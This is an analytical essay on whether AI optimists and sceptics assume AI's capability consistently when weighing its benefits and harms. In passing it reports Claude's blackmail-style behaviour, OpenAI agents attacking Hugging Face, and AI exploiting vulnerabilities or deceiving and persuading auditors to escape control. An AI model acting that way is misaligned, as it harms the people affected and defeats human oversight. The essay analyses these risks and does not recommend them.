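| Persuasion | Willing listeners, accurate claims | Listeners who do not suspect the purpose |

Secrecy is the most important item in the last column. A drug company can order materials openly, hire hundreds of chemists and try again after each failure, while a poisoner has to buy little, trust few people and succeed before anyone reports him. An AI that makes both of them better at chemistry may help the company far more, because chemistry was its main obstacle. This gives an optimist a reasonable case for thinking the harmful ability unlikely. The case is weaker if AI can replace accomplices, because fewer people could then report the poisoner to the police.

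Clinical trials, by contrast, delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms. Before a new medicine can help the public, researchers have to show that it is safe and effective in people, which can take years. Someone making a poison doesn't need to run these trials. If trials delay the cure, AI could be capable of the harm well before anyone benefits. An author who expects cures to come slowly because of trials therefore can't assume that the dangers will come just as slowly.

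Optimists also argue that defenders will gain more from AI than attackers. Security is the field where people can best observe this contest, and the evidence so far is mixed. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press, describe a rush to repair flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. The finders gave defenders a chance to act first. But the repairs caused some outages, and the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed one of the repairs for a failure at the National Security Agency in November 2026, when some systems did not restart as expected. That month, Oracle repaired a flaw in Java that a start-up had also found with the help of AI.

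A security update can even help attackers. According to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite, hackers use language models to analyze an update and find the flaw it fixes. They can then attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

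Defenders are also limited by how quickly people can check an AI's work. Mythos Preview took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its kind, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. An attacker can skip most of that checking because a failed attack does him little harm, but a defender who rushes out a bad repair may shut down her own systems.

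HAWK's designers could withdraw it before anyone used it, so the flaw did no damage, whereas PHP was already running on websites everywhere, and each operator had to act. These cases suggest that AI should help defenders most with new systems that they can check before release, and least with old ones that nobody maintains. An optimist can reasonably expect software to become safer in the long run as people find and remove its flaws, but the years before then are more worrying because attackers can also search the old software for flaws.

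### Does the premise cover loss of control?

Most of this evidence concerns misuse. Swoboda and colleagues point out that arguments about misuse and loss of control assume different capabilities. A person can do harm with a narrow tool, but scenarios in which AI escapes human control typically assume a system with general abilities at or above human level. The 2022 drug-discovery program could suggest a poison to a murderer, but it could not plan or resist being switched off, so it is not evidence that AI might escape control.

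Security work comes closer to requiring the same skills as doing harm. Swoboda and colleagues list exploiting unknown vulnerabilities as one way a superintelligent system could defeat human attempts to control it. An AI that finds software vulnerabilities has one of the skills it would need to escape the computer its operators run it on. The cryptography work also required persistence. In the AES project, Claude worked for three days with only three substantive prompts from a researcher.

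The outcome of that project also depended heavily on human direction. In its first runs, Claude wrote that there was nothing easy to find, and its plans later drifted towards a different encryption method. It was capable of finding the attack, but did so only because the researcher insisted that it keep going. A later model might find such an attack without that insistence.

Persuasive AI may cause loss of control more easily than it enables mass propaganda, because voters can ignore a chatbot, while the people who check an AI's work have to read what it writes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway their human auditors. Their experiments don't test this, since the participants were members of the public discussing government policy and charity. A trained auditor who expects deception might be harder to persuade.

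For loss of control, then, the premise holds only weakly in chemistry and partly in security and persuasion. It becomes stronger as authors promise more independent AI. Someone who predicts that AI will run a laboratory or a company for months without supervision assumes that it can make long plans, deal with obstacles and get people to cooperate. She can still argue that it won't be inclined to use those abilities against its operators, but she can't also claim that it will lack them.

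## Do the authors who promise large benefits assume weak AI when they discuss harm?

Authors who promise large benefits are most open to the charge of inconsistency, because their promises commit them to highly capable AI. Andreessen is the clearest test case. His June 2023 essay addresses five feared harms, and he has discussed the subject in several interviews since. He also has influence in Washington. *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), an announcement of one of those interviews by the think tank CSIS, lists him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

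Andreessen's essay mostly does not assume weak AI when it discusses harm. He denies that AI will kill everyone because he thinks it will want nothing, which is a claim about what AI will be inclined to do, not what it will be able to do. He also accepts that AI will be strong enough to help criminals and hostile governments. His argument is flawed for a different reason, which is that he applies different standards to AI's good behaviour and its possible bad behaviour.

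### What Andreessen promises

Andreessen writes that smarter people do better at almost everything, from school and work to health and settling conflicts, and that over 4,000 years people have used their intelligence to raise living standards about 10,000-fold. He expects AI to add to that intelligence, giving every scientist and doctor an AI collaborator and giving generals AI advisers whose better judgement will make wars less deadly. He thinks people will do far better at everything they now use their intelligence for, and will be able to take on challenges from curing all diseases to interstellar travel.

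Andreessen's promise is slightly more cautious than it sounds. He describes humans taking on challenges with AI's help, not AI by itself, and people can take on a challenge and fail. He sets no dates, and he expects rapid progress only if society allows it. But the promise still requires very capable AI. A program that only organized what biologists already know would not bring a cure for every disease within reach, so a defender can't defend the essay by supposing that he had narrow tools in mind.

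Andreessen goes further in a passage about censorship, where he calls AI the likely "control layer for everything in the world". People who fear losing control of AI usually have to explain how it would get out of a laboratory and gain power over banks, factories and electricity grids. If his forecast is right, they won't need to, because a capable AI will already run these systems. Safety will then depend on what it tends to do and on whether people can overrule it.

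### Why he thinks AI will not kill everyone

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction from AI a category error, the mistake of crediting something with a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that animals come from billions of years of evolution in which they fought to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

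Andreessen compares AI to a toaster only to deny that AI is alive. Because a toaster is also feeble, the comparison may make AI seem feeble too. But he does not claim in the passage that AI would be unable to kill people, so he does not contradict his promise of powerful AI.

Later that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the technology writer Ben Thompson asked Andreessen why AI's intelligence was no cause for worry. Thompson said that chimpanzees might once have told themselves that smarter humans would be harmless, and now they live in zoos. Andreessen replied that evolution works through conflict and has wired living things for combat, while AI has no such history and "has what we design into it".

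Andreessen's reply answers the fear that AI will have an instinct for domination, but AI might also dominate people because doing so is useful to it. A chess program has no violent ancestors, yet it takes its opponent's queen because that helps it win. An AI pursuing some result in the real world might push people aside for the same reason.

He also cannot rely on the point that people control AI. He treats their control today as if it settled whether they will still control AI when it is much more capable, which is the question in dispute.

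Andreessen's remaining argument is that AI is safe because it has only what people design into it. This assumes that developers succeed in giving AI the tendencies they intend and no others, but he does not defend that assumption. Jacobs objected in the margin of the essay that chatbots had invented court rulings even though nobody designed them to.

### Can an AI be compassionate and want nothing?

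Andreessen promises an infinitely compassionate tutor. Something that wants nothing cannot feel compassion, so the tutor's compassion has to be a way of behaving rather than a feeling.

But "goal" also has two meanings, either a conscious desire or a result that a system reliably works towards. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without wanting to. If compassion means only compassionate behaviour, a goal should mean only goal-directed behaviour, and a machine can have a goal in that sense without being alive.

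The tutor Andreessen promises needs goals of this kind. He writes that it will accompany each child through every stage of development and help the child reach their full potential. To do that, it would have to choose lessons by whether they help, notice when one fails, and try something else. He also says that AI assistants for adults will maximise every person's outcomes, which describes a system working towards a result even more clearly.

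If he means that AI has no conscious desires, he may be right, but an AI could do great harm without them. If he means that AI will not work towards results, he contradicts his promise of tutors and assistants that do.

His best reply is the one he gave Thompson, that people will decide which goals AI has. This makes the tutor compatible with his claim that AI has no goals, but it also changes that claim to "AI has only the goals people give it". The fear of hostile AI, instead of being a category error like fearing an angry toaster, becomes a practical worry that developers won't do their job well, and evidence can count for or against that worry.

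Elsewhere in the essay, Andreessen worries about bad design. He warns that a small group of partisans is trying to decide what AI may say, and that how AI is allowed to operate may matter more than anything ever has. In effect, he fears that the wrong people will give AI the wrong values. So he already accepts that an AI that is not alive could have harmful tendencies if its designers chose them. He still has to rule out that well-meaning designers could produce such tendencies by mistake, and his remarks about toasters and evolution do not rule that out.

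He also uses the achievements of intelligent humans as evidence for the benefits AI will bring, but rejects comparisons with humans or animals when the subject is danger. A fair defence is that the benefits come from people using AI, so evidence about people is relevant to them, whereas the danger in question comes from AI itself. But this defence does not cover people who use AI to do harm, since intelligence has helped humans build weapons as well as hospitals.

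### The paperclip argument

Thompson also asked about accidents, such as the "paperclip problem". In this scenario, people give a superintelligent AI the goal of making paperclips, and it turns everything on Earth, including the people, into paperclips. The thought experiment illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal.

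Others have accused Andreessen of inconsistency, and he has made a similar accusation against people who warn of AI risk. He told Stratechery that their argument rests on two beliefs that don't fit together. One is that the AI is a genius that can evade every control, make its own chips and manipulate people. The other is that it is "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips". In his view, anything clever enough to turn the whole world into paperclips would also be clever enough to see that paperclips are not all that matters.

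Thompson then asked whether Andreessen was also separating intelligence from motivation, since the AI he described would be more intelligent than humans yet have no will or drive. Andreessen answered by comparing the orthogonality thesis to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, because believers in the thesis have to suppose that AI will behave unlike any normal person or thing. This does not address Thompson's point, since a superintelligence with no drives would also be unlike any normal person.

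"AI will have no goals" and "AI will be too intelligent to choose a foolish goal" cannot both describe the same machine, but he could mean the second reply as a fallback in case the first is wrong. The second would then need its own evidence.

Andreessen's evidence was that anyone could already have a moral argument with a chatbot, and that chatbots were very good at it. This shows that an AI can reason about morality, but not that it will act on its conclusions, just as a fraudster may be able to explain why fraud is wrong. *PropensityBench* later found that a model's general capability is a poor guide to whether it will behave safely. Andreessen's reply offers little reassurance, but it does not assume that AI is weak, because it relies on what chatbots could already do.

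### What evidence would change his mind?

In the essay, Andreessen complains that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. Thompson asked Andreessen what would prove his own view wrong, and Andreessen gave two kinds of answer.

The first was an appeal to existing systems. He asked Stratechery's readers whether any of these systems were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of Earth. He also joked about a hostile "baby" AI in a Californian laboratory that wants to take over the world but can't get the chips because Nvidia has sold out. These remarks are the closest he comes to playing down AI's power when discussing harm. They do not contradict his promises, because they concern the AI of 2023 and the promises concern future AI. However, such reassurance goes out of date as AI improves.

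In May 2026, Andreessen argued that scepticism about AI formed even six months earlier was already out of date, according to *Marc Andreessen on Builder Culture in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary of an episode of his firm's podcast. By that standard, we can infer almost nothing about AI now from the harmlessness of chatbots in 2023.

In his second answer, he said he would change his mind if an AI started doing devious things on its own initiative, built its own chip factories or fusion generator, or hired someone to kill him and left a trail of payments. He deserves credit for giving definite conditions, but most of these events would come late. An AI that could build chip factories against its operators' wishes would already be very hard to stop.

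Blackmail-style behaviour in Anthropic's model Claude may have been an earlier warning. According to the same summary, Andreessen cited Anthropic's finding that the behaviour came from writing about dangerous AI in the training data. He blamed the people who had written warnings about dangerous AI, on the grounds that their stories taught the model how such an AI behaves and the model copied it. He advised against building a killer AI, and against training an AI on texts that tell it that it is one.

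This explanation fits his view that AI has no desires of its own, since an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill. But a blackmail victim suffers whether the blackmailer is sincere or playing a part. The explanation also weakens the premise his 2023 argument needed, because if Anthropic did not intend the behaviour, an AI can have tendencies that nobody designed into it.

He could answer that choosing the training data is part of design, so this was a design error with a known remedy. That would keep his position consistent, but it would also mean that developers can make such errors and that safety depends on finding them before they do serious damage. In this case, the developer traced the cause after the behaviour appeared.

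Andreessen told Stratechery that engineers build a technology, test it, discover the risks and work out how to contain them, as people have done since fire. This method has a good record and doesn't depend on AI being weak. But it works only if failures show up in testing and the first serious failure leaves people able to correct it, and people who fear loss of control doubt both conditions.

### Crime, war and China

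Andreessen openly assumes strong AI when he discusses misuse. He rejects four of the five risks he discusses but readily accepts the fifth, agreeing that criminals, terrorists and hostile states will find AI useful. He also states the premise linking AI's benefits to its harms, which critics usually have to add themselves. "The same capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of bad guys", he writes, make it powerful in the hands of good ones.

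He sees no need for new laws, only for better prevention and prosecution, because hacking the Pentagon and making a biological weapon are already crimes. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence. For example, people could counter fake videos by building systems that verify real ones with cryptographic signatures. He has no doubt that a world full of AI will be much safer than the present one.

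None of this conflicts with his promises, but it requires defenders to stop nearly every attack. Andreessen also expects AI to be everywhere, like air, because anyone can learn to build it and open-source versions are spreading. There would then be many potential attackers. Suppose they make 100 serious attempts to cause a catastrophe, and defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that defenders stop all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, that chance falls to about 10%.

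Society can tolerate a few successful frauds, and defenders can learn from them, but even one engineered pandemic may be too many. The law is also least effective against the attackers who matter most here, because a member of a doomsday cult who expects to die has no reason to fear prison. Andreessen may have good answers to these points, but he does not give them in the essay, and his argument falls well short of justifying his certainty that the world will be safer.

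He ends the essay by calling a Chinese victory in the race for AI dominance the greatest single risk of AI, because he believes that China's government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that system. This fear makes sense only if AI is powerful. It also makes his assurance that people will control AI less comforting, since the danger here comes from the people in control.

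Andreessen fears Chinese dominance of AI but also believes AI will be everywhere, and if everyone has AI, it is hard to see how one country could dominate it. Thompson raised part of this problem when he asked whether open-source AI would help China. Andreessen told Stratechery that he assumes Chinese spies already get the equivalent of nightly updates from American laboratories, so China will have the latest technology in any case. He would accept limits on chip exports if they could keep a hostile government years behind, but he doubts they would hold for long.

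On that view, a country has to win by putting AI to use faster than its rivals rather than by keeping it to itself, and the essay recommends this approach for the United States. The position is coherent, but it does not explain why a country that came second in adopting AI could not use it for surveillance at home.

### Jobs

Andreessen also argues that AI will not cause mass unemployment, even if machines replace all existing human labour. In that case, he writes, productivity would soar, prices would drop almost to zero, and people would have money left to spend on new things. Entrepreneurs would create new industries to meet that demand and would hire both people and AI. If AI took over those jobs as well, the cycle would repeat.

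Here he assumes strong AI, but he does not explain why entrepreneurs would hire people for the new jobs if AI could do those better too.

He could answer with the economic idea of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce either 100 medical reports or 20 lessons, while a person can produce either 2 reports or 1 lesson. The AI is better at both. But each lesson from the AI means 5 fewer reports, while each lesson from the person means only 2 fewer. Society gets more of both if the AI concentrates on reports and the person teaches.

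However, comparative advantage protects wages only while AI time is scarce. If companies can add more AI for almost nothing, they don't need to save it for what it does best. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), his firm's summary of an April interview, gives some support for near-term scarcity because it mentions a coming shortage of computing power. But in the essay he reassures readers about inequality by predicting that competition will drive prices down until everyone on the planet can afford AI. Comparative advantage protects wages less as AI becomes cheaper and more plentiful, so he would need another reason, such as a lasting preference for human teachers or carers, to support his claim that technology "never will" destroy jobs.

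Andreessen still expects AI to become highly skilled. On The a16z Show, he predicted AI coders and AI doctors better than the best human ones. Yet according to the firm's summary of *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he described AI as augmenting people's thinking more than replacing them. Common Dreams reported the same month that he had dismissed talk of AI job losses as "all fake" and predicted a "massive jobs boom".

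An AI doctor better than any human could clearly replace a doctor, at least for the parts of the job that depend on medical knowledge. Andreessen's most developed reply is in *Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Lenny Rachitsky published in January. He distinguished tasks from jobs and argued that a job outlasts the tasks in it. He also pointed out that birth rates are falling in many countries, including the United States and China. He expects AI and robots to arrive just when there are too few workers, so those who remain will be more valuable.

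Falling birth rates are a good reason to expect demand for labour, but they take decades to have an effect. If AI doctors and coders arrive within a few years, there could be many more workers than jobs long before populations shrink. His optimism therefore depends on both how good AI gets and how fast it spreads through the economy.

### How fast will things change?

Thompson came closest to telling Andreessen directly that his views were inconsistent. Andreessen had described himself as holding a "constrained" view of the world, a term he took from the economist Thomas Sowell. People with this view distrust visions of total change, whether utopia or doom, and prefer gradual improvement. Thompson objected that Andreessen was "unconstrained as far as the potential upside of AI". Andreessen seemed to expect drastic change from AI only when the change was good.

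Andreessen told Stratechery that he expected benefits to come step by step too, as small, tangible improvements rather than miracles. He expected problems to emerge along the way and people to solve them. He compared AI to the web browser, which he helped create. Critics warned from the start that the browser would bring hacking and stolen credit card numbers. They were right, but he thinks the web has plainly done more good than harm.

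This reply removes the contradiction, because a long series of small steps can lead to very large changes. It does tone down his essay, which described a possible economic boom greater than any in history. But if AI eventually becomes capable enough to cure all diseases, the dangers that come with that capability will also arrive, even if progress is gradual. Gradual progress gives people time to prepare for those dangers, but it doesn't remove the need to prepare.

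By 2026, Andreessen was more explicitly applying the same caution to both sides. According to a16z's summary of the April interview, he thinks utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because the world is messy and contains eight billion people. In the interview with Rachitsky, he called AI the philosopher's stone because it turns sand, the raw material of chips, into thought. He said AI was already producing new mathematical theorems, and that some of the world's best programmers had conceded that it wrote better code than they did. But he doubted that it would simply sweep the world. He said American productivity had been growing at about half the rate of 1940 to 1970 and a third of the rate of 1870 to 1940, so AI was entering an economy used to very little technological change.

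In a June conversation published in *Beyond P(doom)*, he argued that AI's largest effects are still to come, and that many of the main obstacles delaying them are institutional, such as regulation, policy and a lack of infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

Andreessen is therefore describing an AI that is already powerful but slow to change society. That view is consistent, but it addresses some fears better than others. If AI becomes dangerous mainly after people have put it in charge of power grids and banks, slow adoption postpones the danger, as it does mass unemployment. But a criminal or terrorist needs only one copy of a capable model, and does not have to wait for hospitals, schools and regulators to adapt.

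In the January interview, Andreessen says he expects AI to become very good at reasoning in every field where people can verify the answers. Hacking is such a field, because an attack on a computer either works or fails. It is much harder to verify whether an AI means well. If he is right about where progress will be fastest, AI's ability to break into computers may improve faster than people's ability to make it trustworthy. He doesn't draw this conclusion, but his account supports it better than it supports the idea that safety will keep pace by itself.

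### Dismissals based on motive

Other optimists have published shorter dismissals with less to test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that the computer scientist Andrew Ng called the warnings of September 2026 science fiction and a wave of public relations meant to influence regulation. Ng had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023.

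"Science fiction" could mean that AI will never be powerful enough to threaten humanity, or that it will never behave like a villain in a film. Only the first meaning would conflict with a promise of very powerful AI. Ng used the same phrase three years apart, which suggests that his view does not depend on the limits of any particular model. If his view did rest on AI's weakness in 2023, he would need to check whether that reason still held in 2026, after AI had learned to prove new theorems and outdo leading programmers.

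Stephen Messer makes a larger promise in *The death of humanity* (2026), a commentary for Fortune. Its summary says that humanity's death is not coming, that everyone telling that story is selling something, and that "the most magical age in human history" is coming instead. The last two claims cannot contradict each other about AI's capability, because the accusation is about people and the promise, though it suggests remarkable technology, names no ability that AI would have.

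Andreessen also questions his opponents' motives. He borrows the economists' story of the Baptists and bootleggers who both supported the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely wanted to save society, while the bootleggers wanted to sell illegal drink without legal competition. He thinks the AI debate also has sincere believers and company bosses who want regulation to keep out their rivals. But he acknowledges that exposing motives is not enough and that the arguments need an answer on their merits.

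He is right about that. A bootlegger who profits from the ban may still be correct that drink is harmful. Motives can justify extra scrutiny, but then investors who profit when people stop worrying about AI should get it too. Claims about motives imply nothing about what AI will be able to do, so an author can combine them with any promise about AI without contradiction.

In the objections that Russell answered in 2019, Zuckerberg and Etzioni complained that others overlooked AI's benefits when weighing them against its risks. They did not argue that AI would be too weak to cause harm or would have no motive to. The benefits they had in mind require only moderately capable systems, and pointing them out does not commit anyone to a view on how capable AI will become. Their objections therefore give no ground for calling them inconsistent.

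### Verdicts

The table applies the five questions to each of these positions. A verdict of "consistent" means only that the author's assumptions about capability can all be true together.

| Author | Benefit asserted | Harm denied | Ground of denial | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | With AI, people do better at everything that takes intelligence and can take on all diseases and interstellar travel | AI kills everyone | AI is not alive and has no goals of its own | Consistent with an unstated premise: developers give AI only the tendencies they intend |
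| Andreessen, 2023 | The same | Misuse makes the world more dangerous overall | Existing laws and defenders who use AI | Consistent: he grants the harmful ability |
| Andreessen, 2023 and 2026 | AI coders and doctors better than the best humans | Mass unemployment | New demand, jobs that outlast their tasks, falling populations | Consistent with an unstated premise: employers will still prefer people for enough of the work |
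| Andreessen, 2026 | AI reasons very well wherever people can verify the answers | Sudden, sweeping change, good or bad | Societies and institutions adapt slowly | Consistent with an unstated premise: dangerous uses must also wait for wide adoption |
| Ng, 2023 and 2026 | None in these remarks | Human extinction | The warnings are science fiction and public relations | Undecidable: "science fiction" could refer to capability or to propensity |
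| Messer, 2026 | The most magical age in history | The death of humanity | People who predict it are selling something | Undecidable: neither claim specifies what AI will be able to do |
| Zuckerberg and Etzioni, as answered by Russell in 2019 | Safer cars and better diagnosis | No specific harm | People who warn of AI overlook its benefits | Undecidable: the complaint assumes no particular limit on AI |

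## Do the authors who expect modest AI apply that to benefits and harms alike?

Mostly they do. The best-known authors who think AI is limited, or that it will change the world slowly, expect less good from it as well as less harm, so the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to them. But their estimates of benefit and harm depend on the same assumption, so if it is false, both are too low.

### AI as normal technology

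Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI, as they have with earlier tools, and that it will transform society over decades. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

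Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and finally industries reorganise around them. Each stage takes time, however good the invention. Electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. AI may be following the same path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

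This argument applies to benefits and harms alike, because Narayanan and Kapoor think both come mainly from people using AI. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capability automatically brings power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. For example, a brilliant adviser with no budget or access to important systems has little power. This is less reassuring if the adviser is an AI that is good at breaking into computers, since it might be able to get that access itself.

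Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since applied the argument, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, to the most popular promise about AI, that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. They agree that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but argue that clinical trials would still take years. This suggests that they don't assume strong AI only when discussing benefits.

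Kapoor and colleagues also want to find faster ways to test drugs. They can try to remove the obstacles to AI's benefits while keeping the obstacles to its harms without contradicting themselves. But the more they speed up adoption, the less they can rely on slow adoption for safety, and the more they need other defences.

### Does slow adoption restrain misuse?

Slow adoption does little to restrain criminals, so Narayanan and Kapoor propose other defenses against misuse. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be enough, and that defenders should filter emails, block malicious websites and strengthen their own systems. They recommend controlling dangerous materials and equipment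 to guard against biological weapons.

None of these defences requires weak AI, but one of the essay's supporting remarks comes close to assuming it. The essay says that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. This resembles the search-engine reply, which Nielsen answered by pointing out that an AI good at science would also combine scattered findings. The essay describes a future with AI far more advanced than in 2025, so its authors can't assume that such an AI would be no more useful to a terrorist than a search engine.

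Their conclusion can hold without this remark, because a terrorist with expert advice still needs materials, and controls might stop him from getting them. The reassurance then depends on whether those controls can stop people who are better informed than today's amateurs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Armed forces that fear falling behind a rival may adopt AI much faster than hospitals, so the evidence of slow adoption may not apply to the military.

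Narayanan and Kapoor base their answer to loss of control on how organisations come to trust a technology. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. This is a good answer to the fear of a clumsy machine, but a deceptive one might behave well until it had more power. They call deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings. They may be too optimistic about detection, but their argument does not assume that AI is stupid.

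### Two limits on what AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor predict some limits on AI capability. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their reason is that chance limits how well anyone can do either, and skilled people are already close to the limit. They apply this to benefits and harms alike, since better forecasts would be useful and mass manipulation would be harmful.

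The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI out-persuaded human experts, are evidence against this prediction but do not refute it. One objection, which Narayanan and Kapoor had raised to a similar test a year earlier, is that people often give to charity willingly. They had also said it was unclear how much to allow for people's limited patience, which matters here because AI's lead seems to have come largely from its long, fast replies. Still, the results make it harder to believe that the best human persuaders are near the limit of what is possible.

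### What would prove the view wrong?

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The two publications came to represent opposite views of the future, and their authors have debated each other repeatedly.

In their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. None of their six objections is that Narayanan and Kapoor assume strong AI in one place and weak AI in another.

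*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what authors from both sides agree on. Their agreement depends on "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. It could do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

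Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. The *AI 2027* authors accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that, until then, AI will spread gradually and people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to switch to others. Three of them gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI.

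Both sides agree on much of what strong AGI would mean, and disagree mainly about how soon it could exist. Narayanan and Kapoor told Asterisk that no laboratory will produce it just by making its models larger. They think AI would also have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would slow its development.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also write, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that a new breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect slow effects even from rapid progress. This is hard to reconcile with the concession above. If strong AGI within a decade would refute the view, someone who gives strong AGI in that period a probability of 0.1 can give the normal view at most 0.9. If a breakthrough raises the first figure to 0.3, the maximum falls to 0.7. The maximum stays the same only if the breakthrough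 is no evidence that strong AGI is closer.

Because Narayanan and Kapoor think progress in the laboratory is not the main obstacle, they can say this about many breakthroughs, but not all. In the same guide, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automates the research that makes AI better. Evidence that AI is getting good at research should therefore lower their confidence at least a little.

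Narayanan's (2026) main claim in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, was that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread, reports that Narayanan had earlier named a more modest test, saying he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

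The larger test may come soon if his opponents are right. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, who debated him, saw only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

### Critics who doubt the technology itself

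The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna doubt the technology much more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat promises of AI salvation and warnings of AI doom as two kinds of hype that exaggerate what the technology can do. They promise no great benefit from AI, so their dismissal of extinction risk is consistent with their view of the benefits.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is similarly even-handed. She opens her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) by recalling confident predictions that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. She argues that people keep mistaking success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence, a mistake that would inflate hopes and fears equally.

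The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that language models alone will lead to general intelligence, but he does not dismiss AI risk. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and urged US senators to regulate AI. He thinks unreliability is part of what makes some AI systems dangerous.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, responded to the extinction warnings of September 2026 with *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligence and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, but he still expects their pursuit of it to do damage. His example is an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, OpenAI had removed restrictions on the agents and given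 them dangerous features to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

Newport expects both the benefits and the harms of AI to be modest. If the companies behave responsibly, he expects useful products and steady improvement; if they don't, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He is also sceptical about large-scale job losses. When Sal Khan, the founder of the online school Khan Academy, predicted them, Newport replied in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Khan's examples hardly pointed to general economic devastation.

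Newport's certainty is harder to defend than his consistency. He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible. That may justify thinking it unlikely in the next few years, but it doesn't show that two particular companies can't build it. He also dismisses self-improving AI as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s, but an old idea can still come true once the technology is good enough.

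### Did earlier dismissals promise large benefits?

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is easier to interpret than his more recent phrase, "science fiction". People might one day overcrowd Mars, but nobody has landed there yet, so the problem can wait.

Ng did promise large benefits elsewhere, calling AI "the new electricity" and saying in 2017 that he had trouble thinking of an industry it would not transform within several years. But he had in mind AI with modest abilities. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016, he offered the rule of thumb that AI could soon automate mental tasks that take a typical person less than a second of thought. Spotting a damaged part on a conveyor belt is one such task, and factories could use a program that does it millions of times a day. Such programs could transform industries without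 being able to outwit anyone, so Ng's two claims were consistent.

Russell answered the Mars comparison by changing it to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived. His version has become more apt since then, because by the time of the joint essay in Asterisk, major AI companies were saying they would achieve superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. If Ng still wants to dismiss the danger as distant, he has to argue that these companies are wrong about their timetable.

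The 2016 AI100 report, which Russell criticised for dismissing superhuman robots, predicted that AI would have potentially profound benefits for society and the economy by 2030, in fields such as transport, health care and education. This is consistent with its denial that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, because it expected the benefits to come from specialised applications. The report also claimed that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. Neither position required that claim, and Russell was right to ask for evidence.

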